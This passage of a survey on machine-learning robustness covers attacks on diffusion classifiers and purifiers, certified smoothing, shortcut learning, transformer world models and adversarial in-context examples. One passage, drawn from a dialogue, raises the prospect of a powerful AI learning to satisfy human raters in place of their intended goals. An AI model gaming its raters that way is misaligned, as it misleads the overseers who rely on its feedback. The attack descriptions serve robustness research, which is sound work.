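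That assumption puts every event's probability within about one in a million of its true value, because almost all the volume of such a ball is near its surface. But the even spread puts only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of class A inside radius 1, far less than the true share and far less than class B's billionth. The model therefore labels everything there as B, when the true odds are 1,000 to 1 for A. An attacker can take nearly any point of class A, move it inward by at most 0.01, and get a confident wrong answer. The likelihood under the model rises as the point moves inward, so a likelihood threshold would not catch the attack. As with the brittle Bayesian models of Owhadi and colleagues, the error is a tiny difference in probability but an enormous ratio.

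### Classifying an image by removing noise from it

Diffusion models, which now generate most artificial images, revived the idea. A diffusion model learns by taking an image, adding random noise of some strength, and predicting the noise from the noisy result. The network also receives the strength t and the class y. For a new image, let E_y be its average error when told that the class is y:

E_y(x) = average over t and the noise of w_t · |predicted noise − actual noise|².

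Apart from a small constant, −E_y is a lower bound on log p(x|y). Using it in place of log p(x|y), with all classes equally common, gives

p(y|x) = exp(−E_y) / Σ_c exp(−E_c).

In effect, the classifier cleans the noisy image once for each label, as if it showed a cat, then a dog, and so on, and picks the label that gives the smallest error. If the errors are 50 for "cat", 52 for "dog" and much larger for everything else, "cat" gets a probability of 88%.

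Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, tested this on 512 CIFAR-10 images. Their full method, the Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC), first adjusts the image over five gradient steps, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 in total, so that the diffusion model can denoise it more easily without a class label. To save time, they also trained a network that predicts the noise for all ten classes at once.

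| Classifier | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 0.01 |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 95.90% | 53.32% | 84.77% | 0.01 |
| Generative, exact likelihood from a diffusion-type model | 95.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 15.78 |
| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% | 9.76 |
| RDC, all classes at once | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 1.43 |
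| RDC, one class at a time | 88.18% | 80.07% | 84.76% | 9.86 |

The figures for the diffusion classifier alone are the most trustworthy of the new ones, because AutoAttack can follow its gradients directly. Although the classifier was trained without adversarial examples, its accuracy under ℓ2 attacks is 77%, equal to the average for the adversarially trained networks on RobustBench. Under ℓ∞ attacks its accuracy is 36%, compared with 0% for an ordinary network and an average of 53% for the adversarially trained networks.

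With the adjustment step, RDC beat the best adversarially trained network of the time by 4.8 points in the ℓ∞ norm, or about 24 of the 512 images. Adversarial training has since caught up with the faster version. The current record is 75.28%, measured on the full test set, with clean accuracy almost four points higher and far less computation. The slower version would still be ahead if its 80% holds up.

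RDC may be less robust than measured, because the attack on it used an approximate gradient. Computing the exact gradient through five adjustment steps needed too much memory, so Chen and colleagues computed it as if the adjustment left the image unchanged, an approximation known as BPDA. For a version with one adjustment step, they could run both attacks, and robust accuracy was 69.92% with BPDA and 69.53% with the exact gradient. The approximation made little difference in that version, but its errors could add up over five steps.

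RDC also did better than adversarial training against StAdv, an attack that moves pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness. RDC was 89% accurate under this attack, compared with 3% to 5% for the adversarially trained networks in the table. But the diffusion classifier alone had exactly the same accuracy with and without the attack, so StAdv may not work on diffusion classifiers.

### Whether faithfulness is what helps

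To isolate the effect of modelling the images, Chen and colleagues took the network that predicts noise for all classes at once and trained it only to get the labels right. It classified 82% of test images correctly, but its robust accuracy was 0%, and it could no longer remove noise or generate recognisable pictures. The design and the classification rule were unchanged, so the original network's robustness must come from learning to denoise.

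However, a more accurate p(x|y) does not necessarily make a classifier more robust. The classifier in the third row of the table computes this likelihood exactly, also using a model trained to remove noise, but has no robustness. Two other generative classifiers in the same comparison scored 0% and 8% in the ℓ∞ norm. Averaging over noisy copies probably improves robustness by blurring the fine patterns that a small perturbation can reverse.

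The Gaussian example shows how this could work. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to every input changes the best weights for the two coordinates from 4 and 111 to 2.9 and 1.1, so the move that reversed the answer now has little effect. Adversarial training changed the weights in the same way. If this is right, the diffusion classifier is robust partly because it ignores some real information in the images.

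Chen and colleagues offer a different kind of support by proving how an ideal diffusion classifier would behave. It favours the class whose stored examples are closest to the image, and it had 100% robust accuracy in their test. But they define the ideal model as one that fits both the training and test images. Each attacked image was therefore very close to its own original, which was stored with the correct label, so the result is weak evidence of robustness on new photographs.

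### The collapse of diffusion purification

Purification instead adds noise to the incoming image, uses a diffusion model to remove it, and passes the cleaned image to an ordinary classifier. The best-known version, DiffPure, at first seemed to have 71.29% robust accuracy at 8/255. Chen and colleagues reduced this to 44.53% with an attack that used exact gradients and larger steps.

Because the noise is random, an attack must average its gradient over many draws of the noise. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) used 20 draws. In *DiffBreak* (2024), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu used up to 128 and also found errors in how all earlier attacks computed the gradient. In some of those attacks, rounding made the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass.

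They also objected to testing each altered image only once. Suppose the classifier gets an altered image wrong in 20% of purifications. A single test will usually count that image as a success for the defence, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has an 89% chance of fooling the classifier at least once. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) had made the same point in *DiffHammer*. After fixing both problems, Kassis and colleagues reduced robust accuracy to below 17.19%. Taking a majority vote over many purifications restored some of that accuracy, but they then reduced it to about 0% by using smooth changes that spread across neighbouring pixels.

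*TARO* (2026) points out that these smooth changes follow a measure of visual similarity and don't stay within the usual norm limits, so the 0% isn't comparable with the figures at 8/255. It confirms that standard purifiers collapse under this attack and reports 85% and 90% for two newer ones. Given what happened to DiffPure's first figures, those numbers need time and adversarial testing before anyone relies on them.

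How much of this applies to diffusion classifiers depends on which part of a purifier fails. Chen and colleagues blame the ordinary classifier at the end, which a diffusion classifier doesn't have. In their tests, attacks never made the diffusion model produce a picture of another class, but traces of the perturbation survived the cleaning. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) likewise finds that purifiers rarely restore the original image. Kassis and colleagues argue that the attack steers the denoising network towards images that the classifier will get wrong, and a diffusion classifier depends on the same kind of network. They tested only purifiers, but the 36% for the diffusion classifier alone shows that an attacker can do a lot of damage through the denoiser.

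RDC's adjustment step is a mild form of purification, so doubts about purification also apply to it. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) concluded that purifiers resist attacks mainly because their randomness hides the effective attack directions. Chen and colleagues' results fit this. The adjustment followed by an ordinary classifier gave 71.68% robust accuracy when each step used one random noise level, but 2.34% when each step averaged over all of them. With the diffusion classifier, the averaged version still gave 73.24%, so randomness can't account for most of RDC's result. But all these figures come from BPDA, which *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found to be a weak attack on diffusion purifiers because the purifiers substantially change even clean images. RDC's adjustment is smaller, so BPDA's approximation should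 be more accurate for it.

### A guarantee against every attack

A mathematical guarantee would settle such doubts. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, first proved a limit on how quickly a diffusion classifier's output can change as the image changes. The limit is the same for images of any size, but it is loose. On average, it guaranteed that the label would stay the same only for image changes up to an ℓ2 distance of 0.156, and it could never guarantee this beyond 0.39.

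They got much further with randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the leading class wins a share p_A of the copies, and the runner-up wins p_B, no change shorter than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result. With σ = 0.25 and shares of 99% and 1%, R is 0.58. This matches the formula that Ford and colleagues used to predict the distance to the nearest error, because a flat boundary is the worst case for a given error rate in noise.

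Smoothing works with any classifier, but most classify noisy images poorly. Chen and colleagues adapted the diffusion classifier to take noisy images as input without further training. On 512 CIFAR-10 images, it had a clean accuracy of 91.2% and guaranteed the correct label within a distance of 0.25 for 82.2% of images, within 0.5 for 70.7% and within 0.75 for 54.5%. The original smoothing method, with an ordinary network, had guaranteed the correct label within 0.5 for 43% of images.

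The 70.7% is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while the 84.77% for adversarial training at the same limit is an upper bound that better attacks could reduce, so the true gap may be smaller than the difference between these figures. Computing the guarantee took up to a billion runs of the network for each image, by the researchers' count. The guarantee also provides little protection under the ℓ∞ norm. If every pixel value changes, a guarantee at 0.5 covers changes of only up to about 2 levels out of 255, while the usual limit is 8.

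### Shortcuts instead of attacks

Generative classifiers have done better against shortcuts, a problem that involves no attacker. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere, like the film markers that the X-ray networks read. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) explains why ordinary training encourages shortcuts. Once a shortcut gives the right answer on most examples, the loss on them is nearly zero, so training does little to make the network learn anything else. A generative classifier has to model the whole image, so it must learn more than the marker.

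They trained diffusion classifiers on four image datasets and a similar classifier for text on a fifth. They then measured accuracy where the shortcut fails, such as on blond men when nearly all the blond people in the training data are women, or on slides from a new hospital:

| Dataset | Ordinary classifier | Best of three methods against shortcuts | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds and backgrounds) | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
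| CelebA (hair colour) | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (text) | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier did best on all five datasets, by half a point on CelebA and by more than 46 points on Waterbirds. On ordinary test data, it was better on three datasets and worse on two, with a drop from 90.6% to 79.8% on the text comments. Li and colleagues trained every model from scratch, so extra data can't explain the gains.

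They cite earlier findings that robustness to adversarial examples does not carry over to shifts like these, and their own analysis suggests one reason a model can have one kind of robustness without the other. In a simplified Gaussian problem, generative classifiers relied more on features that vary little within a class. This helps against a shortcut that holds for most examples but fails badly for the rest. But in the problem studied by Ilyas and colleagues, the coordinate that made the best classifier fragile also varied very little within each class.

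## Transformers whose learned map or algorithm can be checked

Street maps, sums and brackets follow rules that people can state exactly. Researchers can train a transformer (the kind of network behind current language models) on examples that follow such rules, compare what it learned with those rules, and test how well it handles small changes. They can't directly check a classifier of cat photographs this way, because nobody can write down the process that produces the photographs.

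### Taxi routes through Manhattan

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers on routes through a Manhattan street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route listed a starting point, a destination and a series of turns such as "N" or "SW". The models learned to predict the next turn and never received the map. One model trained on shortest routes, another on routes that would be shortest if the streets had slightly different lengths, and a third on random walks.

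Nearly all the turns the models predicted were legal, and 97% of the routes that the first model planned between new pairs of intersections were the shortest possible. But legal moves can be weak evidence of a map. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

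They therefore designed two stricter tests. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are legal after both. The compression test samples 30 continuations to which the model assigns high probability after one route, and the model fails if it assigns low probability to any of them after the other. The distinction test checks whether the model separates two different positions, using continuations that are legal from only one of them. The researchers also forced detours by sometimes replacing the model's choice with a random legal turn that still left a way to reach the destination.

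| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | Detour chance 1% per turn | 10% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 20% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered street lengths | 5% | 24% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The shortest routes average about 40 turns, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn affects roughly a third of them. About the same share failed, which suggests that a single detour usually made a route fail.

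Vafa and colleagues then drew the map implied by each model's generated routes. Their program added a false street only when real streets couldn't account for a route. The resulting maps had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would have to pass above others. A map drawn from correct routes, with random mistakes added at the model's own error rate, was much closer to the real one. The researchers concluded that the models were very far from having recovered the street map. The impossible map in their main example came from the random-walk model, which handled detours best.

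Two models trained on the board game Othello showed a similar contrast. The one trained on championship games scored 0% for compression, and the one trained on artificially generated games scored 98%. When random legal moves replaced 10% of each model's choices, the first model finished 5% of games without an illegal move, and the second finished 97%.

In both settings, the models that passed more of the structural tests also performed better under disruption. But the training data could explain both results. Random walks and artificial games contain the unusual positions that detours lead to, which are mostly missing from shortest routes and expert games. The random-walk model was also trained on about 30 times as many routes as the shortest-route model.

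### The map inside the random-walk model

All these tests used only the models' outputs. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk model's internals and found an accurate map there.

They averaged the model's activations over many visits to each intersection, which gave every intersection its own direction. Comparing new activations with these averages identified the taxi's current position 99.7% of the time. To test whether the model used this information, they subtracted the direction for the true position from the activations and added the direction for another intersection next to the destination. The model then chose the turn that would be right from the new position in 93% of 200 cases, and never did so without the edit. The activations also contained the connections between intersections. Given a position and a legal turn, a simple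 readout found the correct next intersection 89% of the time.

The failures came mostly from how the model stored the map. It fit 4,516 intersection directions into 1,600 dimensions, and 90% of their variation lay in only 244, so the directions overlapped. When the signal for the true position was weak, the signal for another intersection could exceed it, and the model would output a turn that was legal there but not at the taxi's real position. Most mix-ups did no harm because intersections with the same legal turns had similar directions. Serious errors became more likely on long rides while the taxi was still far from its destination, a situation that hardly ever occurred in training. The test routes used for drawing the map began a median of 32 moves from the destination, compared with 9 in training.

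This also explains why the control with random mistakes looked so different. A model that is wrong about its position makes patterned errors, which can look like evidence of false streets. The compression test had a similar problem. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes to the same place, and 94 failed the test, even though the model had represented the correct intersection at the end of both routes in every pair.

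Strengthening the signal for the correct position after each move raised the share of rides without illegal turns from 91.5% to 97.3%. On rides with detours, where the least likely legal turn had a 75% chance of replacing the model's choice, this repair raised the share from 63.1% to 71.9%, so more than a quarter still failed. A narrower model trained on random walks had an equally readable map but mixed up positions a third as often, and it succeeded on 77.5% of the rides with detours without any repair.

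The original diagnosis is much better supported for the models trained on shortest routes. By the same measure, the position could be read reliably at only 13% of intersections in one model and 17% in the other, and both failed almost every ride with detours. Together, the results suggest that a model needs something like the map to handle heavy detours, but that having it isn't enough. Changing how a model is trained may also help, even with the same routes. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training a shortest-route model to predict several turns at once made it more robust to rare detours.

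### Linear regression inside a prompt

A prompt can serve as a small training set. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, gave transformers 40 worked examples of an unknown rule, followed by a new input. Each example paired a list of 20 numbers, x, with an answer y = w·x. The weights w stayed the same within a prompt and changed between prompts. Altering an example therefore changes both the model's input and the data from which it infers the rule.

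For a simplified transformer with one linear attention layer, earlier researchers had worked out the algorithm that training produces. The network takes a single step of gradient descent on the examples, starting from w = 0. For the inputs used here, its prediction is

ŷ = (c/M) × Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_new),

where M is the number of examples and c is a constant. Changing one answer yᵢ by Δ therefore moves the prediction by cΔ(xᵢ · x_new)/M. Unless xᵢ and x_new are exactly at right angles, an attacker can choose Δ to produce any prediction at all. Anwar and colleagues proved that such an attack exists at every stage of training.

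Suppose c is 2/3 and xᵢ · x_new is 4. With 40 examples, moving the prediction by 5 requires changing one answer by 75. Ordinary answers mostly lie between −10 and 10, so the attack alters only one example but changes it a lot. The attacker can instead keep the answer unchanged and alter x. The theorem guarantees that either x or y can look normal, but not both.

Ordinary least squares has the same flaw, as its breakdown point implies. The flaw is avoidable on this task. These data contain no noise, so the 39 unaltered examples all fit one w exactly, and a method that looked for the w fitting the most examples would ignore the altered one. The linear transformer has the right form for clean data and correctly carries out a standard algorithm, but it is fragile in the same way as that algorithm because neither the form nor the algorithm allows for a wrong example.

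Larger transformers, built like the language model GPT-2, were also vulnerable. In an eight-layer model, changing the x of one example brought the prediction close to the attacker's target, while an attacker who could change only answers usually had to change several. The vulnerability of these models was not simply that of a known algorithm. Attacks computed for the single gradient step made their predictions worse but did not produce the attacker's target. Attacks computed for the transformers also transferred poorly to least squares, the algorithm some earlier researchers believed such transformers had learned.

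In adversarial training, Anwar and colleagues attacked the examples in each prompt, using five gradient steps, and trained the model to give the right answer anyway. Training against three altered examples gave substantial protection against seven. Accuracy on clean prompts fell very slightly when the attacks altered x and moderately when they altered y. Adding this training at the end worked about as well as using it from the start. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) describes a case in which adversarial training leads to the best possible robust method.

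Longer prompts also reduced the effect of a fixed number of altered examples, but not the effect of a fixed proportion. The same is true of the formula above, which divides each example's effect by M. Clean examples dilute the altered ones in these prompts because they are all evidence about the same w, whereas clean documents do little to dilute a backdoor in pretraining data.

### How far data can determine what a network learns

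Anwar and colleagues found that attacks transferred well between small transformers trained from different seeds but poorly between large ones, even though the large ones performed about equally well on normal prompts. They suggest the large models learned different algorithms for the same task, though they did not examine the computations directly.

Zack M. Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* presents evidence that training data can determine more than this suggests. Its optimistic character, Simplicia, describes transformers trained on some of the sums in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. The networks learned to correctly answer sums they had not seen. One kind of network places the numbers on a circle and uses trigonometry to add the angles.

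A slightly different network finds the midpoint between the two numbers instead. On a clock face, the pairs 2 and 4, 1 and 5, and 11 and 7 all add up to 6, and their midpoints all lie on the line from 3 to 9, so the line gives the answer. If the numbers are opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre, where the lines for all the sums cross, so the network uses a second circle with the numbers in a different order.

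Simplicia's other example is word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Two programs, word2vec and FastText, produced lists that looked completely different after training on different collections of text. When researchers instead described each word by its similarity to a shared set of reference words, the two programs' results looked very much alike. The statistics of English seem to have determined the relationships between words.

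Simplicia's opponent, Doomimir, replies that modular arithmetic, unlike messier tasks, has one correct solution. He also points out that human raters make mistakes and that training rewards whatever they approve of. Simplicia answers that networks tolerate heavy label noise as long as the correct label is the most common one.

That condition holds for random errors but can fail for systematic ones. Suppose every rater mistakes the same poisonous mushroom for an edible species. However many photographs they label, its most common label will be "edible", and a model that perfectly matches the structure of the labelling process will repeat the mistake. Doomimir makes the stronger claim that a powerful AI trained this way would learn to satisfy the raters instead of adopting the goals they intended. That claim needs further assumptions about how such systems work, which the mushroom example does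 not.

### Two rules that fit the same training data

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that networks that perform equally well on their training data can compute their answers in different ways and so behave differently on other inputs. Different computations don't always lead to different answers, since the two methods for modular addition both give the right answer to every sum. They cause a problem only if they disagree on an input that wasn't in the training data.

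They draw on singular learning theory, which describes how Bayesian learning chooses between regions of a network's parameter space. Each region has a loss ℓ and a complexity λ, called the local learning coefficient. A low λ roughly means that many nearby settings of the parameters work almost as well. With n training examples, the log of the odds in favour of a simple solution u over a complex one v is approximately

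n(ℓ(v) − ℓ(u)) + (λ(v) − λ(u)) ln n.

The formula favours the simpler solution when the losses are equal, and can favour it even when it is less accurate. For example, if v has a loss lower by 0.01 and a λ higher by 10, the formula favours u until there are about 9,100 examples. Networks train by gradient descent, which need not follow Bayesian odds, so this is an analogy with some experimental support. In one experiment that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite, transformers learning regression from prompts first approached a simpler solution that worked on new tasks, then moved to a more complex one that memorised.

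Later work by members of the same group measured how a network's internal structure responds to changes in its data. They use a quantity called susceptibility, which *Structural Inference* (2025) introduced. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, define it for one part of a network and one training example as

χ = −Cov(φ, loss on the example − average loss).

The estimate comes from sampling many slightly altered versions of the trained parameters that still fit the data fairly well. φ is how much the average loss rises when only that part of the network varies, and Cov is the covariance across the samples. The result approximates how φ would change if the example had slightly more weight in training. Koh and Liang's influence formula approximates how a prediction would change.

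Wang and Murfet tested the idea on strings of brackets. A string such as (()) is correctly nested, while )( has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but isn't nested. They left every string of the second kind out of the training data, so a network could get all its training examples right by checking the nesting or merely by counting. They then used susceptibilities to find training examples that affected the complexity of one solution more than the other's, generated more examples like them, and trained 100 networks on each dataset:

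| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted kind of string |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| More strings that are nested except for two extra closing brackets | 0.4% |
| More strings with nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets | 49.7% |

A network scores close to 100% here if it checks nesting and close to 0% if it counts. With the first addition, all 100 networks learned to count. Both rules label every added string correctly, so nobody could have predicted the change by looking for wrong labels or for examples on which the rules disagree.

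The second addition also had the intended effect. Wang and Murfet had expected it to make counting more complex, but it instead made checking the nesting simpler. They suggest that the changes may have been too large for an estimate based on tiny changes.

They also changed how heavily training tokens were weighted for a language model with 3 million parameters, targeting its induction circuit, which continues a repeated phrase by finding the earlier occurrence and copying what came next. Giving the relevant tokens no weight almost completely prevented the circuit from forming, and giving them two or four times the usual weight made it form sooner. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, similarly predicted which data would help a transformer learn a pattern from physics faster, then confirmed the prediction by retraining.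 All these models are small, and estimating susceptibilities takes a lot of computation, so it isn't clear how well the method would work on a large language model.

Sometimes the useful change to the data is obvious without any such measurement. Davis's dialogue mentions a program that learned to play a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was elsewhere, the program still went right. Placing the coin randomly in a couple of per cent of the training games was enough to make the program go for the coin.

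### What robustness implies about structure

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, studied an agent whose reward depends on its decision and on variables such as the weather or a patient's illness. The agent's regret is the difference between its average reward and the best possible average. They proved that if an agent has low regret under a wide enough range of changes to these variables, someone could reconstruct an approximate causal model of its environment from its decisions alone. When the regret is small, the model's errors shrink in proportion to it, and with no regret the model is exact.

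For example, suppose an agent gains 3 points for taking an umbrella if it rains and loses 1 if it doesn't, so the umbrella is worth taking when the chance of rain is above 25%. Someone tells the agent that they will make it rain with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. If the natural chance of rain is r, the total chance is q + (1 − q)r. An agent that starts taking the umbrella when q passes 1/6 must be acting as if r were 10%. Its decisions can also reveal what it treats as a cause. If it ignores a barometer once it learns that someone has moved the needle by hand, it is treating the barometer as a sign of rain, not a cause.

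The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its reward. Taking an umbrella meets this condition, but driving a taxi doesn't, because each turn changes the position.
- The best decision depends on how those variables behave.
- The agent performs well under all changes that act on a variable without depending on the others, and under random mixtures of such changes.
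- The model includes every common cause of its variables, and each variable has a finite number of possible values.

The result holds for almost all such problems, except finely balanced ones. The agent also receives a description of each change, which makes its task easier. This makes the theorem stronger, because it also covers agents that cope without the description, since they could ignore it.

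The conclusion is about the information in the agent's decisions. It doesn't show that the network stores a causal model in a form that anyone could find inside it, the way Beckmann and colleagues found the street map.

Conversely, Richens and Everitt prove that anyone with a correct causal model can work out the best decision under any known change of this kind, and that small errors in the model cause only a small regret. This result concerns what can be computed from the model, but a trained network may contain an accurate model and still use it badly. The taxi model falls outside the theorem's assumptions, but it shows how this can happen. It had an accurate map and still made illegal turns when it confused one intersection with another.

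The result also doesn't rule out adversarial examples. A causal model can be very accurate on average and still badly wrong about the odds between two explanations of a rare input, as in the brittle Bayesian models of Owhadi and colleagues. Such mistakes have little effect on average accuracy while the input stays rare. Under the theorem's assumptions, the agent can adjust if it learns that such inputs have become common, but an attacker can supply one without warning.
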